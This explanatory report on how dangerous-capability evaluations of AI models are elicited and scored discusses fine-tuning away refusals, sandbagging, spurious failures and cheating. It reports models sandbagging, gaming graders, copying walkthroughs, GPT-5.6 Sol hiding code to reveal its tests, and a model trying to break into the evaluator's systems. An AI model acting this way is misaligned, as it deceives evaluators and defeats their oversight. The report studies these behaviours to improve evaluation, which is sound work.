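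Fine-tuning the model to remove refusals brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its scores on general tests. One biology test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and OpenAI puts the human expert score at about 20%. The released model scored about 0% because it refused, while the fine-tuned biology version scored above the experts. Refusals therefore accounted for nearly all of the released model's shortfall, so its score did not measure its biological knowledge.

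The rest of the biology gain was harder to classify. Wallace and colleagues also trained the biology version to use a web browser. They attribute most of its improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals, neither of which necessarily means that the model learned much biology. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had added training data to address that weakness.

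The same effort achieved little for hacking. The specially trained version did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference could be due to chance. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Several other approaches, including supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation. The original model never refused on the hacking tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It had also already been trained extensively to use tools. Its remaining weaknesses were general: it misjudged time limits, made errors in its tool requests and gave up on promising approaches too early. The researchers conceded that their scaffolds were simple and that better ones might have raised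 the scores.

The cost of a fine-tuning run is therefore a poor guide to how much it will reveal, and the contrast with Wei and colleagues' cheap improvement is less strange than it looks from the budgets. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder failed many easy puzzles that a model of its size could learn to solve, while gpt-oss had already learned most of what this kind of training can teach.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A comparison with o3, an earlier OpenAI model below the High level, supported this conclusion, since fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI didn't give other companies' open-weight models the same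 training, so the results are weaker evidence of how gpt-oss compares with those models.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat such tests as necessary. A score from the released version alone is weak evidence of what an open-weight model will do after someone retrains it.

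Fine-tuning also can't replace other kinds of elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that recovering a hidden skill through fine-tuning gives no estimate of what the model could do with new tools or a better scaffold. The biology version of gpt-oss improved as much as it did partly because it had a browser and was trained to use it.

### Can fine-tuning detect sandbagging?

A model may also score low because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusals for safety reasons. It also distinguishes sandbagging that developers have planted for research, as in password-locked models, from sandbagging that arises from the model's own learned objectives.

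If a model is sandbagging, more attempts and larger budgets may not help, and its transcripts may look normal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two had password locks, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the locked models. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly. When the rules allowed fine-tuning, it classified two correctly.

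Fine-tuning recovered the hidden skills much better than that result suggests. One of the locked models, Cedar, underperformed on many tests. Fine-tuning it on a single correct demonstration from a test raised its score on that test above the level it reached with the password. The other model, Oak, underperformed only on InterCode hacking puzzles. The testers ran out of time to set up fine-tuning for tasks with tools, and they missed Oak's underperformance. When the researchers tried fine-tuning afterwards, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

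But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Well over half of the gain came from something other than the planted lock, such as ordinary weaknesses that the demonstration happened to fix. The testers had also planned to keep whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which inflates the gain. The size of a jump after fine-tuning therefore does not reliably measure how much a model was hiding.

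Harmless models also improved. One gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the testers continued to suspect it. At noughts and crosses, one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always made the same replies and the model could win by copying the demonstrated moves. A model can therefore learn something new even from very few examples, since a single example may contain the answer to the whole test.

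Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not reveal its hidden hacking skill. Oak's result is less hopeful than that of Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that the effects of training spread widely. To unlock a dangerous capability in a model like Oak, testers need a correct demonstration of it, which they may not have if the skill is beyond any human expert.

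Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden skills did not come back, and scores on most tests dropped. A helpful-only model can therefore answer every question and still perform below its ability. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden skills with this kind of training, perhaps because they often used training examples closer to the tests.

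The evidence from planted locks may not carry over to a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Such a model might be easier to catch if it reasons about its plan where testers can read it, or harder if it adapts to their methods. Jang and colleagues looked for early signs of this behavior in frontier models. Given enough information about their training, some models reasoned explicitly about holding back during reinforcement learning. They did so more often when they found the information in their working environment than when it was in their instructions. But the models' tendency to act on such reasoning was much weaker than their ability to produce it.

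For a capability evaluation, testers don't always need to know why a score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on correct examples from the test itself to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it. If the score then rises, the developer has a more cautious figure to compare with the threshold, though some of the gain may be new learning. If the score doesn't change despite good demonstrations, sandbagging is a less likely explanation, and the developer has better support for arguing that the model is safe because it lacks the skill. A flat score after reinforcement learning alone is much weaker evidence, because a model that never tries the right approach would produce the same result.

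## What is a spurious failure, and how is it found and fixed?

A spurious failure is a failed attempt caused by something easy to fix, rather than by a lack of the ability the testers want to measure. A model that has a skill and is trying to use it can still fail because of a fault in the test. For example, software it needs may be missing, or the answer key may be wrong. A real failure would remain after the fault was fixed.

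Suppose testers ask a model to break into a web server. The failure is real if the model tries the wrong attacks and runs out of ideas, but spurious if it picks the right attack and the server never started. Both attempts score zero, so to tell them apart the testers have to read the transcript, which is the full record of the model's messages, its tool calls and the replies it received. Transcripts can also reveal spurious successes, in which a model gets credit without showing the ability being tested. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used AI tools to find and fix such cases in its own tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

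### The main kinds of spurious failure

Spurious failures can occur when a scaffold's tool format differs from the one the model was trained to use. METR had this problem in 2024 when it tested an early version of o1. According to OpenAI's o1 system card, METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, and the failures METR considered spurious included incorrect tool use.

A test can also have a broken environment, meaning a fault in the files, software or network connections the model uses. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models through nine tests of coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service. In some runs the web browser crashed and the agent lost its place. In others the search tool stopped responding after too many requests. Model providers also limit requests, and if a scaffold doesn't try again after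 hitting a limit, the run can end without an answer, which the grader marks wrong. These faults can be easy to fix. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked.

Graders cause spurious failures when they reject correct answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found several cases in CORE-Bench, where an agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report the results. One task asked for the color of a line in a plot. The grader accepted "blue" but not "light blue" or the numerical code for a matching color. Other tasks didn't specify how many digits to report, so a model could calculate the right number and still fail.

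Conflicting instructions are harder to notice because each may be reasonable alone. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, the task instructions required the agent to leave the answer blank if it couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required it to return some text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models therefore returned an explanation of what was missing, which the grader treated as an answer. Kapoor and colleagues also found that an instruction not to guess lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models sometimes found the right information but didn't answer because they weren't sure it was enough.

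Refusals also cause spurious failures. A model may decline openly (a hard refusal) or stop working on the task without explanation (a soft refusal). The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) covers 6,390 transcripts from its automated safety tests. According to Mohl and colleagues' summary of that work, one model submitted a refusal instead of an answer on roughly 30% of the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that both kinds of refusal had led the institute to underestimate what models could do on a hacking test.

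Finally, a run can hit a limit on steps, time or cost before the model finishes. Kapoor and colleagues' browser agent had 20 steps for each AssistantBench task, so a model that needed 19 steps could pass while an equally skilled one that needed 22 would fail. Kirgis and colleagues warn that if limits cause most of the failures in a test, a small improvement in efficiency can look like a large improvement in ability.

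### When is a failure easy to fix?

Whether a failure counts as spurious can depend on the purpose of the test. CORE-Bench's designers deliberately left out some software packages because installing them is part of reproducing a paper. Mohl and colleagues found that problems with this setup were by far the most common reason for failure on the medium-difficulty tasks. These failures are real if the test is meant to show whether an agent can reproduce a paper on its own, but most of them are spurious if it is only meant to show whether the agent can run and interpret scientific code. Of the two AI models that Mohl and colleagues used to review the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often reported the setup problems as faults, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted them as part of the test.

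In a dangerous-capability test, whether a failure is spurious also depends on who might misuse the model. An experienced hacker could install a missing package in a minute, so a failure caused by that package is weak evidence of what the model could do for him. A novice might not understand the error message, so if the developer's threshold concerns help to novices and the model can't guide one through the installation, the same failure may be real.

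Tool errors are hard to classify because people can only predict whether an error is easy to fix until someone fixes it. METR got much better results from o1 after adapting its scaffold, which suggests many earlier failures were spurious. The fine-tuned gpt-oss model's tool errors look more like a real weakness because they persisted after extensive training, though a better scaffold might have prevented some.

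A less clear-cut example comes from CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known flaws in web applications. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a website and read a secret file, then had to send the contents to another address. The instructions showed the required format with the placeholder "file_path". The model first sent the placeholder itself, then reread the instructions and sent the file's actual path, and the test recorded a success. Mohl and colleagues' human graders rated the problem as a potential ambiguity rather than a clear fault, and careful reading is arguably part of the task. But if the model had stopped after its first message, the test would have recorded a failure even though the break-in had succeeded.

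### How common are spurious failures?

METR's test of o1 on a varied set of multi-step computer tasks produced one of the highest published estimates of the share of failures that are spurious. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a model that was already public. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step. After that, o1 did better than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about as well as humans given two hours per attempt. METR still estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were likely spurious, so it didn't consider the result a good upper bound on what o1 could do.

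The 70% is a rough estimate for an early version of one model in 2024, so it isn't a general rate. The comparison between the two models was also uneven, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only the simple scaffold. But the estimate shows that a large improvement in a score doesn't mean the testers have fixed most of the problems.

Kapoor and colleagues used an AI model to review 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode, a test in which agents write code for scientific problems. In 40% to 56% of the failed runs, depending on the test, the agent had met an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file.

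Kirgis and colleagues list two scoring errors from 2025 that also affected more recent models. A bug in the scoring of HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. METR disclosed the first error and Sayash Kapoor, who had helped to create CORE-Bench, disclosed the second, so even people who know a test well can miss a fault in it.

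Mohl and colleagues found far fewer problems than Kapoor and colleagues when they checked transcripts by hand for tool failures. They confirmed only 10 among 167 transcripts, although they had deliberately picked many that an AI reviewer had already marked as suspicious. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. Kapoor and colleagues reported a share of failed runs, while Mohl and colleagues looked at successful runs as well. On CORE-Bench, Kapoor and colleagues counted installation errors that the agent couldn't get past, whereas Mohl and colleagues treated installation as an intended part of the benchmark.

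Most of these figures come from tests of ordinary work such as coding and web research. They don't establish how common spurious failures are in the hacking and biology tests that system cards report. The rate may differ a lot from one test to another, so a developer has to measure the rate on its own test.

### How much could the score rise?

Testers can estimate the effect of spurious failures from three numbers. Let s be the success rate, f the share of failures that are spurious, and r the share of those that would succeed once the testers fixed the fault. Failures make up 1 − s of all attempts, so:

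corrected score = s + (1 − s) × f × r

In an invented test with 100 attempts, 30 succeed and 70 fail. If 70% of the failures are spurious, 49 are spurious and 21 are real. If 40% of the 49 would succeed after the fix, the model gains about 20 successes and its score rises from 30% to about 50%. If all 49 would succeed, the score rises to 79%. The share of spurious failures is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from a figure like METR's 70% alone how much a score would improve.

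r depends partly on the type of fault. When a grader rejects a correct answer, the model has already done the work, so r should be close to 100%. When a missing package stops a run at its third step, the model may still have 20 harder steps to complete and could fail at any of them.

Testers sometimes discard the spurious failures and calculate the score from the remaining attempts. In the example, this leaves 51 attempts with 30 successes, or 59%. This method still involves a guess about r, because it gives the same result as assuming that 59% of the discarded attempts would have succeeded. That assumption is often too generous for crashes and time limits, because long tasks give more opportunities for something to go wrong and also tend to be harder.

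Measuring r directly takes more work. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether fixing a fault would have led to success or to another error later. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at the moment of failure, correct the fault and continue the run from there, which would have exceeded their computing budget.

### How testers search the transcripts

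Testers start by choosing which transcripts to read. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many they need to read to be confident that a fault is rare. Suppose that 5% of transcripts contain the fault and that a human reader notices it 80% of the time. The chance of finding it in any one transcript is 4%, so the chance of reading 75 transcripts without finding it is 0.96^75, or about 5%. A tester who reads 75 transcripts and finds nothing can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 5%. An AI reviewer that notices half of the faults would need to read about 120 for the same confidence.

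This calculation assumes that faults occur independently across transcripts. In practice, one broken task can ruin every attempt at it, so a tester learns much less from 75 transcripts of five tasks than from 75 transcripts of 75 tasks.

Testers can find faults faster by looking where they are likely to be. Kirgis and colleagues did this for τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test with 50 tasks in which an agent talks with a simulated airline customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy. The test doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, but it's a useful example because Kirgis and colleagues published the details of their review. In results for 13 models, they looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. If better models do worse on a task, they may be finding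 a correct answer that the grader rejects. Testers still need a random sample to estimate f, because a targeted search deliberately picks out the worst tasks.

After reading some transcripts, testers write a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether a failure was spurious. For τ-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues' rubric worked by elimination:

1. Confirm that the grader marked the run as a failure.
2. Check whether the agent broke the airline's policy. If it clearly did, the failure is real.
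3. Check whether the agent reasonably met the customer's request. If it didn't, the failure is real.
4. Look for a fault in the test. The answer key might contradict the policy or the database, or the instructions might allow several readings.
5. Label the failure as spurious only if such a fault is the best explanation for it.

The order matters because a run can contain both a fault in the test and a mistake by the agent, and such a run would have failed even with the test fixed. The rubric covers only failed runs, so it can raise a score but never lower it, even if the grader wrongly passed some of the other runs.

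Next, an AI model applies the rubric to the rest of the transcripts, because a single run can use 100 million tokens or more, far more than a person could read. Kirgis and colleagues used a tool called Docent for this, as did Kapoor and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use another tool.

### How accurate are AI reviewers?

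Testers have to check a sample of the AI reviewer's labels by hand, because its accuracy varies widely. On τ-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues had two models apply the rubric, then checked all 50 tasks themselves and judged 25 to be flawed. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. Both models caught nearly all the flawed tasks, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were false alarms.

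If testers know these error rates, they can correct for them. GPT-5 reported 70% of the tasks as flawed. Multiplying that by the share of its reports that were right (66%) and dividing by the share of flawed tasks that it found (92%) gives the true share of flawed tasks, 50%. In the invented example above, with r at 40%, lowering f from 70% to 50% lowers the corrected score from about 50% to 44%.

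Human reviewers also disagree about which tasks are flawed, so even the human count of 25 is open to some argument. Researchers at Amazon had already examined the same 50 tasks and reported 24 as flawed. Only 20 tasks appeared on both lists, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50.

Mohl and colleagues got much worse results from AI reviewers that had to work across several tests. The table shows how well the reviewers matched human labels on the two kinds of fault most likely to cause spurious failures.

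| Fault | AI reviewer | Share of real faults it found | Share of its reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 16% |
| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 12% |
| Tool failure | Either of the two | 78% | 15% |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 31% |
| Unclear answer format | Either of the two | 61% | 30% |

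The figures in the last column are low partly because the faults were rare. GPT-5.4 correctly cleared 89% of the transcripts that had no tool failure. If 30 out of 1,000 transcripts contained a real tool failure, it would find about 22 of them but also raise about 107 false alarms among the other 970, so only about one report in six would be right. If half of the transcripts contained one, 87% of its reports would be right. An AI reviewer that is dependable on a badly broken test may therefore still produce mostly false alarms on a sound one.

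Lack of context was another problem. Commands fail frequently in these tests, and a reviewer often can't tell whether a failure matters without being told how the designers meant the test to work. Kirgis and colleagues wrote their rubric for a single test and gave the reviewers its policy and answer key, which probably explains some of their better results.

Mohl and colleagues' figures are uncertain. With only 10 confirmed tool failures, the share that GPT-5.4 can find could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The human graders could also see the AI reviewers' reports while grading, which may have made the two agree more. However, Mohl and colleagues made little effort to get the best out of the reviewers, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what this method can do.

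Kapoor and colleagues reported much higher accuracy, with 87% to 100% of reports correct in the samples of 31 to 49 that they checked by hand. But those checks covered labels for whether an agent had followed its instructions or verified its answer, not the label for obstacles in the environment. They also covered only runs that the reviewer had reported, so they don't measure how many cases it missed.

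### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

A fault found in a failed run may not have caused the failure. An agent may hit an error, work around it and then fail for some other reason. Testers can better judge whether the fault was the cause by checking how often it also appears in successful runs. Kapoor and colleagues did this for the three tests in their review.

| Test | Problem | Failed runs | Successful runs |
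|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Obstacle in the environment | 56% | 2% |
| CORE-Bench | Obstacle in the environment | 40% | 11% |
| SciCode | Obstacle in the environment | 44% | 28% |
| AssistantBench | Tool error | 32% | 25% |
| CORE-Bench | Tool error | 90% | 84% |
| SciCode | Tool error | 98% | 100% |

Agents made tool errors in all of the successful SciCode runs and nearly all of the failed ones, so making such errors doesn't explain the failures. Recovering from them seems to matter more. Across the three tests, agents that corrected an earlier error were between 1.5 and 3 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't.

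The large gap on AssistantBench is less informative than it looks because Kapoor and colleagues' rubric counted an obstacle there only if the run ended without a final answer, and such a run can hardly succeed. The gap on CORE-Bench is better evidence, but it may partly arise because papers with complicated software are harder to reproduce for other reasons. The comparison can rule out a suspected cause, as it nearly does for tool errors on SciCode, but testers can confirm a cause only by fixing the fault and rerunning the test.

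### Repairing the test and running it again

If the grader was wrong, testers can correct it and regrade the saved answers without running the model again. Faults in the environment, instructions or tools change what the model does, so after fixing them testers have to run new attempts.

Testers should then repeat the test with every model in the comparison, not just the newest one, because a fault can affect some models more than others. For example, a strict grader may wrongly fail a model more often if the model reports its answers to more decimal places. If a developer repairs a test and runs only its new model on it, some of the apparent progress over the previous model will come from the repair.

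Old results can be hard to repeat. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most of their evaluations, and they skipped one combination of model and test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Providers can also change a model without changing its name. On the day DeepSeek released an updated R1, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old name, so anyone who repeated a test there after that date would have been testing a different model.

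Another option is to remove the flawed tasks, as Kirgis and colleagues did with 25 tasks in τ-Bench. In nine of them, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had database or grading errors. In one of these, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin. Without the 25 tasks, the average score of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

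Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test understated the models' capability by about half, but the arithmetic supports a weaker claim. The models must have scored only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks to average 20.8% over all 50. Those tasks were almost impossible to pass, so removing them was certain to nearly double the score. But nobody knows how the models would have done on repaired versions. Their average over the 50 tasks would have been 20% if they had failed all the repaired tasks and 70% if they had passed them all. The 40.0% figure is a fair estimate only if the repaired tasks would have been about as hard as the others.

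τ-Bench also uses an unusually strict score, known as pass∧5, which counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. This makes it very sensitive to occasional faults. If a random crash ruined one attempt in five, a perfect agent would score only about 33%. With pass@5, where a single success is enough, the same agent would score more than 99.9%. Hacking tests often allow many attempts at each task, and this protects their scores from occasional crashes. It gives no protection against a permanent fault such as a wrong answer key, which makes a model fail the twelfth attempt just as surely as the first.

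## Can the measurement make a model look more capable than it is?

Fixing spurious failures raises a score, but the score may already be too high. It may include spurious successes, or the testers may have tried several setups and reported only the best one.

### Passing without the skill

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes two ways a model can get undeserved credit. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. The paper calls both cheating, though the word needn't imply an intent to deceive.

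CAISI found solution contamination in its own records of Cybench, whose puzzles come from past hacking competitions. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted what it found. In another case, agents discovered a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

A model may also have seen the answer in training. On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra reused a published flaw it had seen in training. OpenAI then switched to newer tasks, but this doesn't help if the model has internet access and someone has already posted a solution.

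CAISI's clearest case of grader gaming came from CVE-Bench, where GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and it passed because the scorer checked only whether the server was down. Tricks like this produced 4.8% of all results in CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, while looking up answers produced 0.3% of results on Cybench. CAISI treats both figures as lower bounds.

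An older example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). One task was to load an open-source language model on a cloud account and make it available to other programs. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but when OpenAI's staff read them, they found that GPT-4o had not completed the task. In one, it had set up a web server with the right interface but no language model behind it. OpenAI reported a score of 0% over 100 trials.

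False passes distort low scores the most. If a grader wrongly passes 3% of failed attempts, a model that never succeeds will still score 3%, all of it spurious. A model that truly succeeds 60% of the time will score about 61%, and only one pass in fifty will be spurious.

Hints can inflate a score too. Some of OpenAI's tasks for GPT-4o were simplified versions that included hints or covered only part of the work. Success on one of these shows that the model can do the task with help or do part of it, so counting it as a full success would overstate what the model can do alone. Fine-tuning causes a similar problem if the training examples teach the model the test tasks, rather than bringing out a skill it already had.

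### How much do shortcuts inflate hacking scores?

The highest estimate comes from Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models one attempt at each of 23 Cybench puzzles, with web search available, and checked every transcript for cheating. They then repeated the test twice, first with a plain instruction not to cheat and then with a stern one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

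| Instruction | Puzzles passed | Passes that involved cheating | Puzzles passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Plain | 42.2% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Stern | 36.6% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The 37.1% is far above CAISI's 0.3%, partly because the two teams counted different things. CAISI reported the share of all runs in which cheating produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues reported the share of passes in which the model had searched for a walkthrough, whether or not it found one. Their models also had dedicated search tools and, in the first test, no rule against using them to find walkthroughs.

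Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 41.5% and 26.1% to cheating, but their other results suggest that cheating inflated the models' apparent capability by less than that. When told not to cheat, the models solved about 35% of the puzzles honestly, so more than half of the gap came from puzzles they could solve but had taken a shortcut on. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without an instruction, only 8 of them cleanly, but solved 20 cleanly after the plain instruction. Two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance, which is too few to explain the increase from 8 to 20.

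The share of runs in which a model tries to cheat is an even poorer guide to how much cheating inflates its score, because many attempts fail. CAISI saw models repeatedly guess Cybench flags, but none of the guesses was right. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs on UK AISI's hacking tests. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff read transcripts before publishing any capability result, and that to their knowledge no successful cheating has affected the published scores.

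Testers can't rely on the model to report what it did. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AI judges do better, at least in clear cases. *EvilGenie*, a 2025 test of cheating on programming tasks, found an AI judge highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and extra hidden tests of the code added little. But in the Cybench study, the AI judge missed more cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages, so Kouremetis and colleagues added a human check and an automatic search for suspicious commands.

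Instructions didn't stop the cheating completely. After the stern warning, eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating, and attempts to find the flag in the test's own files became slightly more common. Isolating those files and using unpublished puzzles would remove the opportunity to cheat.

### Repairing only the failures

A tester who reads only failed runs will miss these spurious successes. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 attempts, and 5 of the passes are spurious. Another 10 attempts failed because of a fault in the test and would succeed once it is fixed. Correcting both errors gives a score of 35%, but correcting only the failures gives 40%.

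Rerunning only the failed attempts can raise the score even when the test has no faults. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 attempts, and an AI reviewer wrongly blames the test for 20 of the 70 failures. If testers rerun those 20 and each has a 30% chance of success, about six will succeed, and the score will rise from 30% to about 36%. The increase comes only from retrying failures while keeping every success. To avoid this, testers should rerun every attempt at an affected task, including the successful ones.

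### Picking the best of several setups

Good elicitation means trying many prompts and scaffolds, and it is natural to report whichever does best. But the best result usually owes something to luck. Suppose that testers try six setups on 50 tasks, and that each setup has the same true success rate of 30%. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate by chance, is:

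√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

If the errors in the six scores are independent, the highest score will on average be about 1.27 standard errors above the true rate. That is 30 + 1.27 × 6.5, or about 38%, even though all six setups are equally good. If the developer's threshold is 40%, a single setup has about an 8% chance of reaching it by luck, but the chance that at least one of the six does is about 41%.

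Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it applies to choosing prompts, even though no one trains the model on the test. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect on public leaderboards, where the top model was probably both good and lucky.

The effect grows with more setups and shrinks with more tasks. With 20 setups instead of six, the best score would average about 42%. With six setups and 500 tasks, it would average less than 33%. The errors are also rarely independent, because testers usually give every setup the same tasks, and an unusually easy set raises all the scores together. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the six scores would average about 36%. And if one setup is much better than the others, it will probably get the best score without much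 luck.

The remedy is to choose a setup using one set of tasks and report its score on another. Testers can try as many setups as they like on the development set, then run the one they choose on the test set. In the example, the winning setup would score 38% on the development tasks but would be expected to score 30% on the test tasks. Wei and colleagues kept their practice and test puzzles separate in this way. This works only as long as testers don't use the test results to improve the setup further.

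Splitting a small benchmark leaves few tasks for the final score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use the tasks more efficiently. Testers first finish their search and fix a shortlist of setups. They then make many different two-way splits of tasks they didn't use in the search. In each split, one part determines how much weight each setup gets and the other supplies the scores. The final result is the average over all the splits. In the paper's experiments with eleven open-weight models, simply reporting the winning setup's score could change the conclusion about whether tuning a prompt had helped.

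A best-of-six result still has some value for a dangerous-capability test, because if the winning setup found 19 real flags, the model can solve those 19 puzzles. But it would be a mistake to expect the same success rate on other puzzles, or to compare the score with a threshold or a rival model's result as if the testers had tried only one setup.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Spurious successes can make a result almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, while UK AISI uses 80%.

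METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
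|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these three results as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats Sol as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do and produces a figure far beyond what the tasks can measure. The longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

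All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating. METR says that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different scaffold might have changed the results.

METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

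### Is a shortcut evidence of a dangerous ability?

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the view that "a win is a win," meaning that a model that reaches the goal by an unexpected route has still shown that it can reach it. Attackers also don't follow the rules of a benchmark. UK AISI deliberately left internet access on in one of its hacking evaluations because a capable human attacker would have it.

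Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what a model will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the model would still succeed if the scaffold or environment changed. They accept that shortcuts show some ability, possibly an important one, but not necessarily the ability the test was designed to measure.

Both sides have a point, depending on the threshold. GPT-4o took the CVE-Bench server down, which is relevant to a threshold about disrupting online services but doesn't show whether GPT-4o can exploit the flaw it was given. Similarly, a model that finds a walkthrough and carries out the attack has shown that it could help a novice with known techniques, but one that only copies the flag from the walkthrough hasn't carried out an attack. Neither walkthrough result is evidence that a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by finding unknown flaws, because nobody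 has published walkthroughs for those.

Some shortcuts show hacking skill outside the test. UK AISI gave a model a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It failed, but AISI believes the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. The test result would show only a failed task, but a developer deciding whether the model is dangerous should take the attempt into account.

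If a developer counts every shortcut as a success, it may conclude that a model has crossed a threshold when the model lacks the skill, and impose unnecessary safeguards. If it counts every shortcut as a failure, it may make the more dangerous mistake of clearing a model that could have done the task honestly. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.8 would have got credit for 8 puzzles when it could solve about 20. For any threshold between about 12 and 270 hours, the counting rule alone would have decided whether Sol crossed it.

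Testers can avoid most of this problem by closing the loophole and running the task again. In hacking tests, they can use unpublished puzzles and leave the internet on, so the model has the tools a real attacker would have but can't look up the answer.

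## What does a post-mitigation number tell the reader?

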